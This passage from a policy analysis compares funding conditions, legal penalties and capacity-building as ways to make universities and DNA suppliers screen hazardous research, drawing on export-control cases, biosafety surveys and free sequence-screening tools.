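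The act also pays people to report fraud. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. If a laboratory won a $2 million grant with an attestation that its leader knew to be false, and a court treated the whole grant as the government's loss, the university would owe $6 million before penalties. A technician who brought the case could receive between $900,000 and $1.8 million. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified research data to win and keep federal grants, and the former employee who sued received $33.75 million.

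Reporting by laboratory staff may be a stronger deterrent than the random audits. A technician sees the experiment and may have heard the laboratory's leader discuss what to leave out of the application, while an auditor in Washington sees only the form.

The act is much less useful against honest misjudgement. A virologist who sincerely thought a mutation was very unlikely to increase transmission has not knowingly lied, even if most colleagues would have disagreed, and the vaguer the definition, the harder it is to prove that the virologist lied. The act is also harder for whistleblowers to use against many public universities. The Supreme Court decided in 2000 that private whistleblowers cannot use it to sue a state, and courts often treat public universities as part of their state. A private university such as Duke is therefore more exposed to lawsuits from its own staff than the University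 of Michigan is, although individual researchers at either may still be liable.

### Which deadlines the agencies have met

The policy gave agencies 90 days (until 18 October 2026) to establish the review body and 120 days (until 17 November) to issue guidance to institutions. It gave institutions 180 days (until 16 January 2027) to set up a review entity, name the official who certifies applications and start annual training.

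NIH seems to have missed the November deadline. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. The entry could have been out of date, although the same list included NIH notices from 13 and 16 November. Other agencies may have been quicker. The list also didn't include an announcement of the review body, but this is weaker evidence because agencies could have appointed its members without an NIH notice.

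The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance, but a later section gives them 120, which leaves some doubt about which deadline applies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. It also says that the suspension of potentially dangerous projects will end only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. Researchers must therefore keep waiting if agencies are late, but the policy sets no penalty for the agencies.

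Institutions have not yet reached their deadline. Soon after the policy came out, UCLA (2026) told its researchers that they did not need to do anything immediately. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* gives 17 January 2027 as the date for full implementation, and four of the university's offices are working on it together. If the guidance appears in mid-December, they will have about a month to adapt their plans. A university in that position could easily name a committee on time without knowing what the committee should do, which would be a fairly innocent form of symbolic compliance.

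### Research that federal money does not pay for

The government can use its grants to a university to learn about research there that it does not fund. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences must evaluate all of its life-science research against the policy's definitions. Once a year, it must tell its main federal funder about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work that others fund. The funder treats this information as confidential where appropriate and includes it in a report to the White House.

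The University of Michigan's *IBC Policies & Guidelines*, a page from its biosafety committee, describes how the university collects such information. Researchers answer biosafety questions on an internal approval form for every life-science proposal, whoever the funder is. Some answers trigger a self-assessment of possible gain-of-function features, and biosafety staff read the results. A university with such a form can extend its screening to a new funder with little extra work, which is probably the strongest practical argument for attaching conditions to the institution instead of to each project.

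But if a foundation pays for work that the government would refuse to fund, the policy requires the university to report it and only "strongly" encourages the university to have plans for preventing it. The university could report the same experiment every year without stopping it and still comply. Officials recognise in the policy that ending all such research would take further action by Congress. CITI Program, a provider of research training, points out that the executive order separately called for a strategy on research without federal funding.

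Institutions that take no federal money risk only their chances of future grants and contracts if they ignore the policy. That risk could influence a young biotechnology company that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but it matters little to a company with private investors and customers.

### Stanford's ethics review of AI grants

A funding condition can also work within a single university. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence required grant applicants to complete an Ethics and Society Review before receiving any money. *Ethics and society review* (2021) describes the first year of the process, which Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues developed to cover risks that existing boards overlook. American universities have boards to protect people who take part in research, but under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying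 the knowledge a study produces. An AI project with no human participants may avoid their review even if someone could later use the system for surveillance.

Applicants wrote a short statement about their project's main risks to society, the principles they would follow to reduce those risks, and how the research design put the principles into practice. The institute first judged the proposals on merit and sent only those it wanted to fund to the ethics panel, which included experts in technology, ethics and society. The panel could accept a statement or discuss it with the researchers, in writing or in person. After the panel made its recommendation, the institute released the money. As in the 2026 pathogen policy, the more demanding review came after the scientific one, so the panel didn't spend time on projects that would never start.

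In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked ten of the seed-grant teams for further discussion, and eventually supported every project. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and data that did not represent the population. In surveys and interviews afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

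These answers suggest that an ethics review can hold up grant money without making researchers resent it. The 58% is harder to interpret. The survey relied on researchers' own accounts, and a researcher might say the review "influenced" a project whether they had replaced the dataset or added a paragraph about fairness. The people asking the questions had created the review, and those answering had just received grants through it and might well apply again. Some of the 42% who reported no influence may have had harmless projects that needed no changes.

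The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of withholding the money from the effect of having thoughtful colleagues read a proposal. A funder could separate the two by making the review compulsory for a random half of its applicants and offering it to the rest as free advice. Independent experts could then compare the plans from before and after the review without knowing which group they came from. They would also need to check the projects again a year or two later, because a team could drop a promised safeguard once it had the money.

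## The case for legal penalties and the record of export controls at universities

A statute, unlike a funding condition, also binds companies that take no public money. Advocates of legal penalties add that institutions that screen out of goodwill may stop when screening becomes expensive, and that fear of prosecution gives them a reason to continue. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Higher Penalties, Other Measures to Incentivize Export Compliance Under Consideration* reports a speech in which Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at the US Commerce Department, said that sanctions "send a powerful message" to build effective compliance programmes in advance.

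Export controls are a good test of this argument. They have applied to universities for decades, and professors can go to prison for violating them, yet universities do most of the checking themselves.

### When a penalty makes screening pay

The deterrence argument fits into one inequality. An institution screens when

C < p × S + R

where C is the cost of screening, p is the chance that someone finds and punishes a failure, S is the sanction, and R is the value of any other benefits of screening.

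Suppose a university would spend $250,000 a year on an export control officer, an assistant and software, and screening would bring in $50,000 a year from contracts it could not otherwise accept. Screening then makes financial sense only if it reduces expected penalties by more than $200,000 a year. If a failure would cost the university $4 million and screening removes a 10% yearly chance of punishment, the expected saving is $400,000 and the university screens. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected saving is only $4,000, too little to justify screening.

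Raising the penalty tenfold, to $40 million, makes little difference at those odds. The expected penalty is then $40,000 a year, so the university still saves $160,000 a year by not screening. Legislators would have to set the penalty above $200 million to remove that saving. Inspectors could remove it with the original $4 million penalty by raising the chance of punishment to 6%. These figures overstate deterrence because they assume that screening prevents every failure. If it prevents only half of them, the deterrent is half as strong.

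Besides a fine, a university may lose its right to export. In American pathogen research, it may also face the five-year funding bar and a false-claims suit.

The inequality leaves out several common reasons for screening or not screening. A biologist who has never heard of export licences can't weigh the penalty for lacking one. An office that has checked shipments for ten years may continue out of habit, and some staff would feel a professional duty to check them even if there were no penalty.

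The inequality also treats the university as a single decision-maker. The university pays for the compliance office and usually any fine, but a researcher decides whether to tell that office about a parcel. For the researcher, screening mostly means paperwork and delay. The University of Manchester told staff in a notice that it was working through export control requests received on or before 7 November 2025, and that further messages might slow its reply. Delays like this might tempt a researcher with a perishable sample not to consult the office.

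### What export controls cover

In the United States, the State Department controls exports of military goods and the Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, which in trade law are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's list includes lasers, sensors and some pathogens. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may need a licence to receive even ordinary goods.

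If an engineer in Ohio explains controlled source code to an Iranian colleague, US law treats the conversation as an export to Iran, known as a "deemed export". According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2020), the Department of Commerce looks only at a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the Department of State considers other nationalities as well. Japan widened its own version of the rule in May 2022. It now covers people living in Japan who are under the strong influence of a foreign government, according to Ito (2024) in *Assessment of the Impact on Research and Education Activities*.

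Most laboratory conversations at American universities don't need an export licence, because the law excludes fundamental research. This is basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A foreign student can therefore work on an ordinary publishable project without a licence. American universities had more than 1.2 million foreign students in 2018 and could hardly have worked if every laboratory conversation had needed a licence.

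The exclusion covers information but not the equipment or organisms used to produce it, which makes it narrower than many researchers assume. A virologist may publish everything about an animal virus and still need a licence to send the virus abroad. A researcher can also lose the exclusion by signing a contract that lets the sponsor block publication. University associations told GAO that the Defense Department was adding such clauses to projects that looked like fundamental research. The department finished new guidance on the subject in August 2025 but, according to GAO, had taken no steps by March 2026 to distribute it to the relevant officials.

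Universities have to work out for themselves when they need a licence, because officials don't see what they ship or hear what is said in their laboratories. GAO counted 292 universities that spent more than $15 million a year on research. The State Department visited three universities between 2015 and 2019, and the Commerce Department's exporter services office visited two between 2013 and 2019, not counting visits by Commerce's enforcement agents. American law punishes exporting without a required licence but does not generally require a university to have a compliance office, so screening is voluntary in that sense.

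### How a university checks its own exports

GAO condensed both departments' published guidance on internal compliance programmes into eight elements. The university's leadership first names the people responsible for compliance, gives them enough staff and publicly supports them. They assess where breaches are most likely, perhaps in laboratories that hold pathogens or work under defence contracts, and write a manual of procedures.

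An astronomer who wants to take an infrared camera to an observatory abroad may need an export licence. The research office sees the trip in the grant proposal and tells the export control officer, who works out which entry on the control list covers the camera. The officer then checks everyone involved against the government's lists of restricted parties. If the camera needs a licence, the officer applies for one or looks for an exception. One exception allows temporary exports, but the camera must normally come back within a year.

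The officer checks the names again just before departure, because the government may have added one since the proposal. If the project also involves controlled technical data, the officer writes a technology control plan, which lists who may have access and may require a locked room or a separate computer network. The university keeps records of the export for five years. It also trains researchers, audits the programme, and gives staff a way to report suspected breaches.

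Universities have broken the rules at most of these steps. *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), summarises ten years of export control violations that academic institutions reported themselves. At least a dozen disclosures involved chemicals, microorganisms or toxins, and at least nine involved recipients on the Entity List. At least nine more involved deemed exports, including four releases of technology to Iranians. In one case, someone took infrared cameras abroad under the temporary exception without meeting its terms.

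BIS attributes most of these breaches to ignorance or confusion. Researchers did not know that a small vial could need a licence, or staff checked the buyer but not the final recipient. This counts against a simple deterrence account, since people would not have learned the rule just because the fine was higher. But the sample leans towards innocent mistakes, because a university that broke the law deliberately would be less likely to report itself. If it did report, it would also have reason to claim confusion.

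### What a university gains by confessing

A university that suspects an export control violation has to decide whether to tell the government. Under Southern Illinois University's *Handling Export Violations and Taking Corrective Actions*, the export control director consults the university's lawyers, investigates with the department concerned, and determines whether a violation occurred and whether to disclose it.

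Disclosing a violation generally halves the starting figure the Commerce Department uses to calculate a fine. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Important Policy Changes* describes a faster process the department introduced in 2022 for minor breaches, which it aims to settle within 60 days. The Justice Department handles criminal cases. Under its March 2026 policy, it will generally not prosecute an organisation that discloses voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances.

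In October 2026 the network equipment company Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $976,000 over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) that the company missed the more lenient outcome because it disclosed the sales when press coverage was imminent. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, concludes from a settlement with Exyte that disclosure does not guarantee leniency in civil cases either, and warns that companies may disclose violations less often if the government punishes those that do.

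In the inequality, the discount is partly a benefit of screening, because a university that never checks its exports will rarely find a breach in time to report it. But a generous discount also reduces the sanction a careless university expects. And an office that checks for breaches will find some the government would never have noticed, so a nervous administrator could prefer not to screen.

### Cases against American universities and academics

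The best-known prosecutions were of individuals. In 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the authorities that vials of plague bacteria were missing. Their investigation found, among other things, that he had sent plague bacteria to Tanzania without a licence, and UMBC's *Export Control Case Studies* still cites him for that breach. He was sentenced to two years in prison in 2004, although most of his convictions concerned research money.

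John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with controlled data from an Air Force drone project, even though the university's export control officer had warned him that the project was subject to controls. A jury convicted him in 2008 and he went to prison. The university received no official sanction, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Penalties for Non-compliance*.

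A more recent case also ended differently for the individual and the institution. Jonathan Soong, an administrator at the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit research organisation, sold US Army aviation software to Beihang University in Beijing, which was on the Entity List. He used an intermediary to hide the sale. When NASA asked the association about its software licensing in China, Soong fabricated evidence of checks on the buyers before admitting what he had done. The association reported him within days, and he was sentenced to 20 months in prison in 2023. In April 2025 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the association, which had disciplined Soong's supervisor, improved its controls and made restitution, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Declines to Prosecute Universities Space Research Association for Export Control Violations* (2025).

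Penalties against universities themselves have been small. The University of Massachusetts Lowell received a $100,000 penalty in 2013 for sending an antenna and an atmospheric testing device to Pakistan's space agency. The items were ordinary, but the agency was on the Entity List, according to the University of Pittsburgh's collection of cases. The same collection includes a 2009 case in which internet users in 36 countries could open Georgia Tech course slides meant for federal employees and contractors. The State Department found that violations had occurred.

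Princeton University reported that it had shipped animal pathogens abroad without licences 37 times between 2013 and 2018. BIS's *Princeton University Resolves Allegations of Export Law Violations with Administrative Settlement* (2021) values the shipments at about $27,000 and gives the penalty as $54,000, or less than $1,500 per shipment. Princeton also had to complete two audits, which may well have cost more than the fine. The law firm BCLP adds in *Universities Beware* that Princeton had to send the government two reports on improvements to its compliance programme.

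Indiana University paid no fine for sending fruit flies to laboratories in 16 countries without licences. The flies carried genetic sequences for part of the poison ricin but posed no danger to the public. The maximum fine in 2024 was $364,992 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the university's 42 violations could have cost it at least $15.3 million. Instead, the university had to train its administrators, give two presentations about the case, and accept a one-year suspended ban on certain exports (BIS, 2024).

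Penalties on companies have since risen sharply. BIS puts civil and criminal penalties at about $324 million in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total. David Peters, the official in charge of enforcement, wants higher maximum fines. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes him as saying the present ones are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". In the university cases, however, officials imposed only a small fraction of what the law already allowed, which suggests that the legal maximum was not what kept those penalties low.

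### What surveys and audits have found

For its 2020 study, GAO visited nine universities and found generally good compliance programmes at the seven that spent most on research and more weaknesses at the other two. Of the nine, four did no risk assessment, four had no manual and two offered no formal training. GAO chose the universities to cover a range of institutions, not to represent the country. It relied on what officials said and did not check whether the universities followed their own procedures, so its findings are better evidence of formal adoption than of implementation.

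*Sponsored Projects*, an internal audit at the University of Texas at San Antonio, sampled ten foreign trips paid for by research grants, out of 117 international trips between September 2017 and December 2018. Researchers had not reported nine of the ten to the research integrity office, and five of the ten were to restricted countries. The sample is small and the missing reports don't show that anyone exported something illegally, but the office can't check what a traveller is carrying if it doesn't know about the trip.

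The University of Cambridge's *Export Control Procedure* (2025) reminds academics that they may commit a crime by acting without a required licence. The UK government set up an advice team for universities in 2021. According to the government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026), the team has worked with more than 155 institutions since March 2022, and export control is among the most common subjects it advises on. Surveys in 2023 and 2025 found rising confidence and more formal policies. But institutions rated themselves, and the 2025 survey went only to those already in contact with the team, so it can't show whether they improved faster than other institutions.

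British enforcement increased over roughly the same period. Criminal investigations of exporters rose from five in 2021–22 to 51 in 2024–25, according to Global Sanctions' *UK publishes notice to exporters on recent HMRC criminal enforcement* (2026). Those figures cover all exporters, and the conviction the government publicised with them was of a man who sent thermal rifle sights to Hong Kong. A university that wrote its first export policy in 2024 could have been responding to the investigations or to the advice team.

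Japan's experience shows the early effects of a legal duty more clearly. From April 2010 the law required universities and research institutions to have internal export control rules, with penalties for the institution. 新谷 and 菊本 (2010), two researchers at the University of Tsukuba, surveyed national universities for a report published three months after the requirement began. They found that 69% did not yet have an effective control system. The obstacles included a shortage of competent staff and difficulties connected with foreign students. Three months is too short to call the law a failure, but universities had known that the duty was coming. The trade ministry, METI, has since supported the law with annual briefings and a guidance manual, now in its fourth version.

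The European Union has binding controls on dual-use exports but only advises institutions on compliance programmes. In September 2021 the European Commission recommended that research organisations adopt a programme with much the same elements as the American one. Universities need not follow the recommendation or report whether they do, so it provides no data on uptake.

### Enforcement, funding and outreach

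Funding seems to have shaped where export screening takes place within American universities. At all nine that GAO visited, researchers had to send proposals to an office that reviewed grants and contracts, which flagged possible export problems. Defence contracts also bring controlled data onto campus, so a university that wants the contracts needs people who can handle the data. A question from NASA, a major funder of space research, exposed Soong. However, universities would have had grant offices anyway, and may have added export checks there simply because it was convenient.

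Enforcement has a clearer effect on universities that have already broken the rules. BIS reports that institutions responded to their breaches by setting up new offices and working groups, hiring compliance staff and buying screening software. But they had disclosed the breaches themselves, so most of them probably had someone who could recognise a violation before they made these changes.

Some direct evidence supports outreach. In June 2022 the Commerce Department began assigning enforcement agents to advise universities at higher risk, and Export Compliance Daily's *US University Dodges Fine After Disclosing Export Violations to BIS* (2024) reports that more than 20 universities are in the programme. The department's enforcement director called the Indiana settlement a direct result of its work with universities, but he had an interest in crediting his own programme, and BIS's ten-year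 totals do not show whether disclosures increased after it started. Other agencies may have targeted their outreach poorly. WorldECR (2022) reports a GAO finding that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI each used only one risk factor to decide which universities to approach.

Criminal law governs export controls and appears to have given universities a reason to seek help, but that help often came from other universities. Officials at seven of the nine universities GAO studied named the annual conference and mailing list of the Association of University Export Control Officers as key resources. Several found the government's advice too focused on industry.

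On this evidence, penalties alone are unlikely to explain why compliance offices spread. The two lowest-spending universities in GAO's sample had weaker programmes, which limited capacity could explain, since the maximum fine per violation is the same for everyone. Deterrence could also explain the difference, because a small university may have less controlled research and so less chance of a breach. Separating the two explanations would require comparing universities with similar research but different budgets.

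### The difficulty of estimating the risk of punishment

Critics of the deterrence argument can fairly object that nobody knows how likely a penalty is. If the penalties against Lowell, Princeton and Indiana were the Commerce Department's only ones against universities from 2013 to 2024, and if all 292 research universities were equally exposed, the yearly chance of a penalty was about 0.09%. At that rate, a university's expected cost would be only about $13,000 a year for a penalty of $15.3 million, the amount Indiana might have owed, and about $46 a year for a fine the size of Princeton's.

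These figures don't establish p, the chance that a university that fails to screen will be punished. Many of the 292 may have screened well or had little to export, so the true chance for a careless university could be much higher. Princeton and Indiana also reported themselves, so their cases are almost no evidence of how often the government catches a university that keeps quiet. Looking for undetected violations has not helped much either. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) noted that an earlier GAO inquiry had warned of the risk but identified no violations.

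Defenders of penalties can reply that administrators respond to the risk they perceive, and that one case may alarm hundreds of them. The Commerce Department evidently hoped for this effect when it made Indiana present its case to directors of other stock centres and to university export control staff. An export control officer told GAO that examples of violations by universities would help her explain to management why she needed more resources. Universities still use Butler's conviction in training material more than 20 years later, although administrators might conclude from the age of the case that prosecutions are rare.

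Recent American policy may offer a better test. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. If universities respond to fear of punishment, they should now be adding compliance staff and applying for more licences. If they mainly lacked advice, mistakes should become more common, especially at small universities. Self-disclosures would be a poor measure because they could rise with either the number of breaches or the number of people looking for them.

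## The case for giving institutions staff, tools and clear rules

On the capacity view, most failures to screen come from a lack of staff, tools or clear rules. For example, a larger fine would not help a university that sends a vial abroad without knowing that it needs a licence.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers, gave the classic statement of this view in "On Compliance", their 1993 article about states and treaties. They argued that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests and generally mean to keep them. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are that the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or its new policies need more time to work. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, describes their remedy as a "management model", which relies more on negotiation and positive incentives than on sanctions.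 Simmons also cites a comparison of nine countries under five environmental agreements, in which a government's administrative capacity (trained staff, money, legal authority and information) proved crucial.

Critics reply that states comply easily because they promise so little. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that among environmental treaties, the depth of cooperation required had a correlation of 0.74 with the amount of enforcement included. This shows that negotiators thought demanding treaties needed enforcement, but it doesn't show that the enforcement worked. It is still a good reason not to assume that whatever gets states to keep easy commitments will also get them to keep demanding ones.

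The Chayeses' three causes of failure are easy to find in research screening. The 2026 US research policy does not define a "non-trivial likelihood", a small college may have nobody able to run a review committee, and universities may have only a month to adapt their plans to federal guidance. Their assumption of goodwill fits screening less well. A state can bargain over a treaty or refuse to sign it, but a university that needs federal grants must accept the funder's terms. A DNA supplier may also skip screening to undercut its competitors. Governments can punish institutions much more easily than states can punish each other, so sanctions are a more realistic alternative to assistance than they are for treaties.

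Downs's objection suggests that help might be enough for steps that take little money or effort, such as naming a contact person or installing a free program. An institution that hasn't taken these steps may only need advice. Turning away a paying customer or delaying a valuable grant is a much bigger sacrifice, and goodwill may not be enough to persuade an institution to make it.

### What American biosafety staff reported in 2024

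Gillum and colleagues surveyed 541 biosafety and biosecurity professionals in March and April 2024, just before the government published its 2024 policy, so respondents were judging the older rules. The researchers excluded 21 people who worked outside the United States and sorted the rest by type of institution (academic, government, commercial, consulting or other) and by whether it was public, private for-profit or private non-profit. Of all respondents, 71% said their institution received federal money.

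Most respondents had little time left to prevent misuse. About 70% spent at least three-quarters of their time on biosafety, which mainly aims to prevent accidents. Only about 7% spent that much on biosecurity, which aims to prevent theft and deliberate harm.

Ratings of the channels for reporting rule-breaking, such as anonymous hotlines, were higher in larger teams. They averaged 3.99 out of five in teams of five or more, 3.42 in teams of two, and 3.32 where one person worked alone. A larger team may well run a better hotline, or give a technician with concerns more people to approach. But the survey did not measure how many problems the channels caught.

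Academic respondents reported limited financial support for oversight, especially under rules without the force of law. On a scale from one (poor) to five (excellent), they rated support at an average of 2.13 for overseeing dual-use research and 1.83 for enhanced pandemic pathogens, both covered by funding conditions. Support for the select agent regulations, which have the force of law, averaged 2.87. Support for dual-use oversight was higher at public institutions (2.42) than at private non-profit ones (1.89). Gillum and colleagues call the funding conditions an "unfunded mandate" and suggest that grants for hazardous projects should include more money for biosafety and biosecurity.

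The higher score for the select agent regulations complicates the capacity view. An administrator with a limited budget will probably pay first for what the law requires. If so, a statute can increase an institution's capacity as well as its fear of punishment, and advocates of legal penalties could cite the same figures. Respondents also did not describe the dual-use policy as unmanageable. Those at public institutions rated its difficulty at 2.85 on average, where five meant extremely difficult, although some may have found it easy because they had few projects to review.

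### Why larger teams go with riskier research

Institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to do dual-use research of concern and to do experiments that could produce enhanced pandemic pathogens. This is probably because a university that opens a high-containment laboratory has to hire people to oversee it, and the laboratory's grants help pay them. Hiring biosafety officers is unlikely to have made the research more dangerous.

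This link could by itself explain why larger teams reported more extra reviews. Suppose that 50 universities do a lot of pathogen research and 40 of them have large biosafety teams, while another 50 do little and only 10 of them have large teams. Suppose also that 70% of the first group review more experiments than the rules require, compared with 20% of the second, whatever the size of their teams. Then 30 of the 50 universities with large teams do extra reviews, compared with 15 of the 50 with small teams, even though team size has no effect.

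Teams of four were the most likely to do extra reviews, at 66%, compared with 56% for larger teams, so the results don't fit a simple rule that more staff means more screening. With groups this small, the difference could be chance.

Gillum and colleagues have published their data, which include the size of each respondent's team and whether the workplace does dual-use research. Anyone could therefore compare large and small teams using only the institutions that do such research. This would remove some of the distortion, but the data don't include how much hazardous research each institution does. They also omit the institutions' names, so several replies from one university would look like replies from several universities.

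### Missing and unclear rules for DNA suppliers

Many DNA suppliers work in countries with no clear rules on screening. Researchers interviewed by IBBIS in 15 African countries described little screening, and the lack of clear rules was the main explanation. Zakaria and colleagues argue that a supplier that screens under these conditions does so "in a vacuum", with no official recognition and no clear place for its staff to report a suspicious order. Across more than 60 countries, IBBIS also found that suppliers tended to lack screening systems if their government had no screening policy.

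However, some suppliers may screen more than their customers realise, because a researcher who orders harmless DNA may never notice that software has checked the sequence. A company that would rather not pay for screening can truthfully say that nobody requires it. To find out whether a rule would change what suppliers do, researchers would have to study what happened after a country introduced one.

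Citing IBBIS's map, IndiaBioscience, an Indian life-science organisation, reports that local policy requires more than 500 of the roughly 700 suppliers worldwide to screen, but that they do not reliably do so. This seems to contradict the explanation, because if the report is right, missing rules can't be the main problem worldwide.

But the duty may often be indirect. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) points out that most suppliers need an export licence for some pathogen sequences, and a company can hardly be sure of obeying that law unless it checks its orders. The law may also be unclear about what to look for. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026), the export guidelines that 42 countries and the European Union follow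 cover sequences that "endow or enhance pathogenicity", without making clear which ones do. France's 2023 list is more practical, because it specifies sequence lengths and names genes of concern. A company that has to work out its duty from vague export rules is in a position much like the one the Chayeses described.

### Free software and ready-made forms

Wheeler and colleagues note that screening sequences requires a supplier to either employ people who understand molecular biology and bioinformatics or buy commercial software. Many suppliers also promise customers not to share their sequences with outsiders, so they can't easily pay another company to screen them. Two free programs address both problems.

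SecureDNA began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019. As Epstein and colleagues explain, it breaks each order into fragments and compares them with fragments of potential bioweapon sequences. Both sets of fragments are encrypted, so the customer's design stays secret and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous DNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors in China, Denmark, Switzerland and the United States, which may reassure suppliers that distrust software from a single country.

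IBBIS's program, the Common Mechanism or "commec", can run on the supplier's own computers. It checks sequences of 50 letters or more in three steps:

1. It looks for genes that make regulated pathogens harmful, and for regulated toxins.
2. It finds the organism whose DNA or protein most closely matches the order, and checks whether that organism is on an international control list.
3. If the organism is on a list but is not a virus, it clears genes with a known harmless function, such as those for basic cell processes.

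Wheeler and colleagues expected that companies could adopt the program "at no cost beyond computing". It covers only regulated threats, partly to reduce false alarms. As a result, it catches only a fraction of the sequences that someone could misuse.

IBBIS also offers free forms for checking customers. Every new customer gives their name, contact details, shipping address and institution, and says whether the DNA is for someone else. Anyone who orders a sequence of concern, one that could help make a dangerous biological agent, must fill in a second form, stating the intended use and providing evidence such as publications, grants or licences. This form also has space for a biosafety officer's signature. The supplier's staff can follow separate step-by-step guidance on the checks. A small company therefore doesn't have to write its own procedure, and most customers have little extra to do.

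### The cost of expert review

Staff still have to judge the answers. Carter and colleagues report that customers often describe their intended use only as "research purposes". Even a detailed description may not help much. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess flagged sequences from organisms including a citrus bacterium and a malaria parasite, and gained "new appreciation" for the people who do this work.

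A biosafety officer's approval would spare the supplier from having to judge whether a customer is legitimate, but some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. Other checks can wrongly count against honest customers. For example, a check for institutional email addresses can flag researchers at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, who often use personal ones.

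*Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, an account of the revised US guidance, reports that many people who commented on the guidance named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening, because it requires experts. A few of the suppliers that Kane and Parker interviewed said much the same. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders a year and its free software flags 1% of them. If a biologist who costs $60 an hour spends two hours on each flagged order, the review costs $12,000 a year. In the deterrence inequality, free software lowers the cost of screening but not to zero, so a supplier still saves money by not screening if none of its customers or regulators care about it.

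AI may reduce the cost further. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on checks of customers' identity and purpose. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to publication and sanctions databases, flagged customers with 90.2% accuracy, against 89.0% for human experts, at about a tenth of the cost. The sample of 41 was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction. The saving comes from gathering and checking evidence, and someone at the company still has to decide whether to send the DNA.

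### Why free tools have not reached most suppliers

Diggans and Leproust (2019) predicted in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that cheaper screening and open tools would enable many more companies to screen. The tools are now free, yet only 69 of more than 700 suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Critics of the capacity view can reasonably conclude that lack of software was not the main obstacle.

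One reply is that the tools need more time and more promotion. IBBIS's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, a funding appeal from 2026, says that fewer than ten people worldwide work full-time on persuading companies to adopt screening tools. Suppliers take a median of seven months from first contact to adopt the screening program commec. In a later update, IBBIS reported that the number of organisations considering, testing or using commec had grown by 21% in a quarter. The smallest whole numbers that fit the update's percentages are 28 organisations at the start of the quarter and 34 at the end, so the program is still far from widely adopted.

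Another reply is that tools work only where someone asks for screening. Zakaria and colleagues argue that weak capacity and missing policy reinforce each other, so governments and funders should tackle both together. IBBIS also relies on outside demand in its own campaign, which focuses on companies in China, India, South Korea and Brazil that sell to the United States and Europe. IBBIS hopes that new American and European rules will motivate these companies, but admits it may have misread their motives. This reply lends a lot of support to the case for funding conditions and legal penalties, because a supplier that installs free software only when an American customer insists on it was probably able to screen all along.

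Some suppliers may need less pressure. One in Latin America now uses commec to screen every order automatically, and a leading supplier in Africa plans to adopt it. They may hope to attract foreign customers. Personal contact may also have helped, since both had met IBBIS staff at least once, but companies that agree to meet a biosecurity organisation may already have been interested.

An experiment could show whether suppliers lack the means to screen or a reason to. Researchers would randomly divide suppliers that don't screen into four groups. One group would get help installing free screening software, another would get letters from large customers who planned to buy only from suppliers that screen, a third would get both, and the fourth would get neither. A year later, the researchers would place test orders to see which suppliers had started screening. The installation help should work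 on its own if suppliers mainly lack the means, while the letters should be enough if they mainly lack a reason, since anyone can download the software. If Zakaria and colleagues are right, the combination should achieve more than the sum of the two separate effects.

The NIH purchasing rule that takes effect in July 2027 will offer a rougher test. It will give suppliers with NIH-funded customers a new reason to screen, while similar companies without such customers will have the same free tools but no new reason to use them. If screening spreads only among suppliers with NIH-funded customers, the others probably lacked customer demand for it. If it spreads equally fast in both groups, the tools and the people promoting them explain more of the increase.

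## The case against strict mandates and the record of gain-of-function pauses

Purchasing rules and fines are both based on the assumption that pressure leads institutions to screen more. Critics of strict mandates think it also leads to evasion and excessive caution. An institution can reduce its risk of punishment by checking experiments carefully, but also by dropping any experiment that might cause trouble, not disclosing doubtful ones, or leaving the field to laboratories that the rules don't cover. A strict mandate could therefore reduce the amount of useful research in a country and leave officials knowing less about dangerous research.

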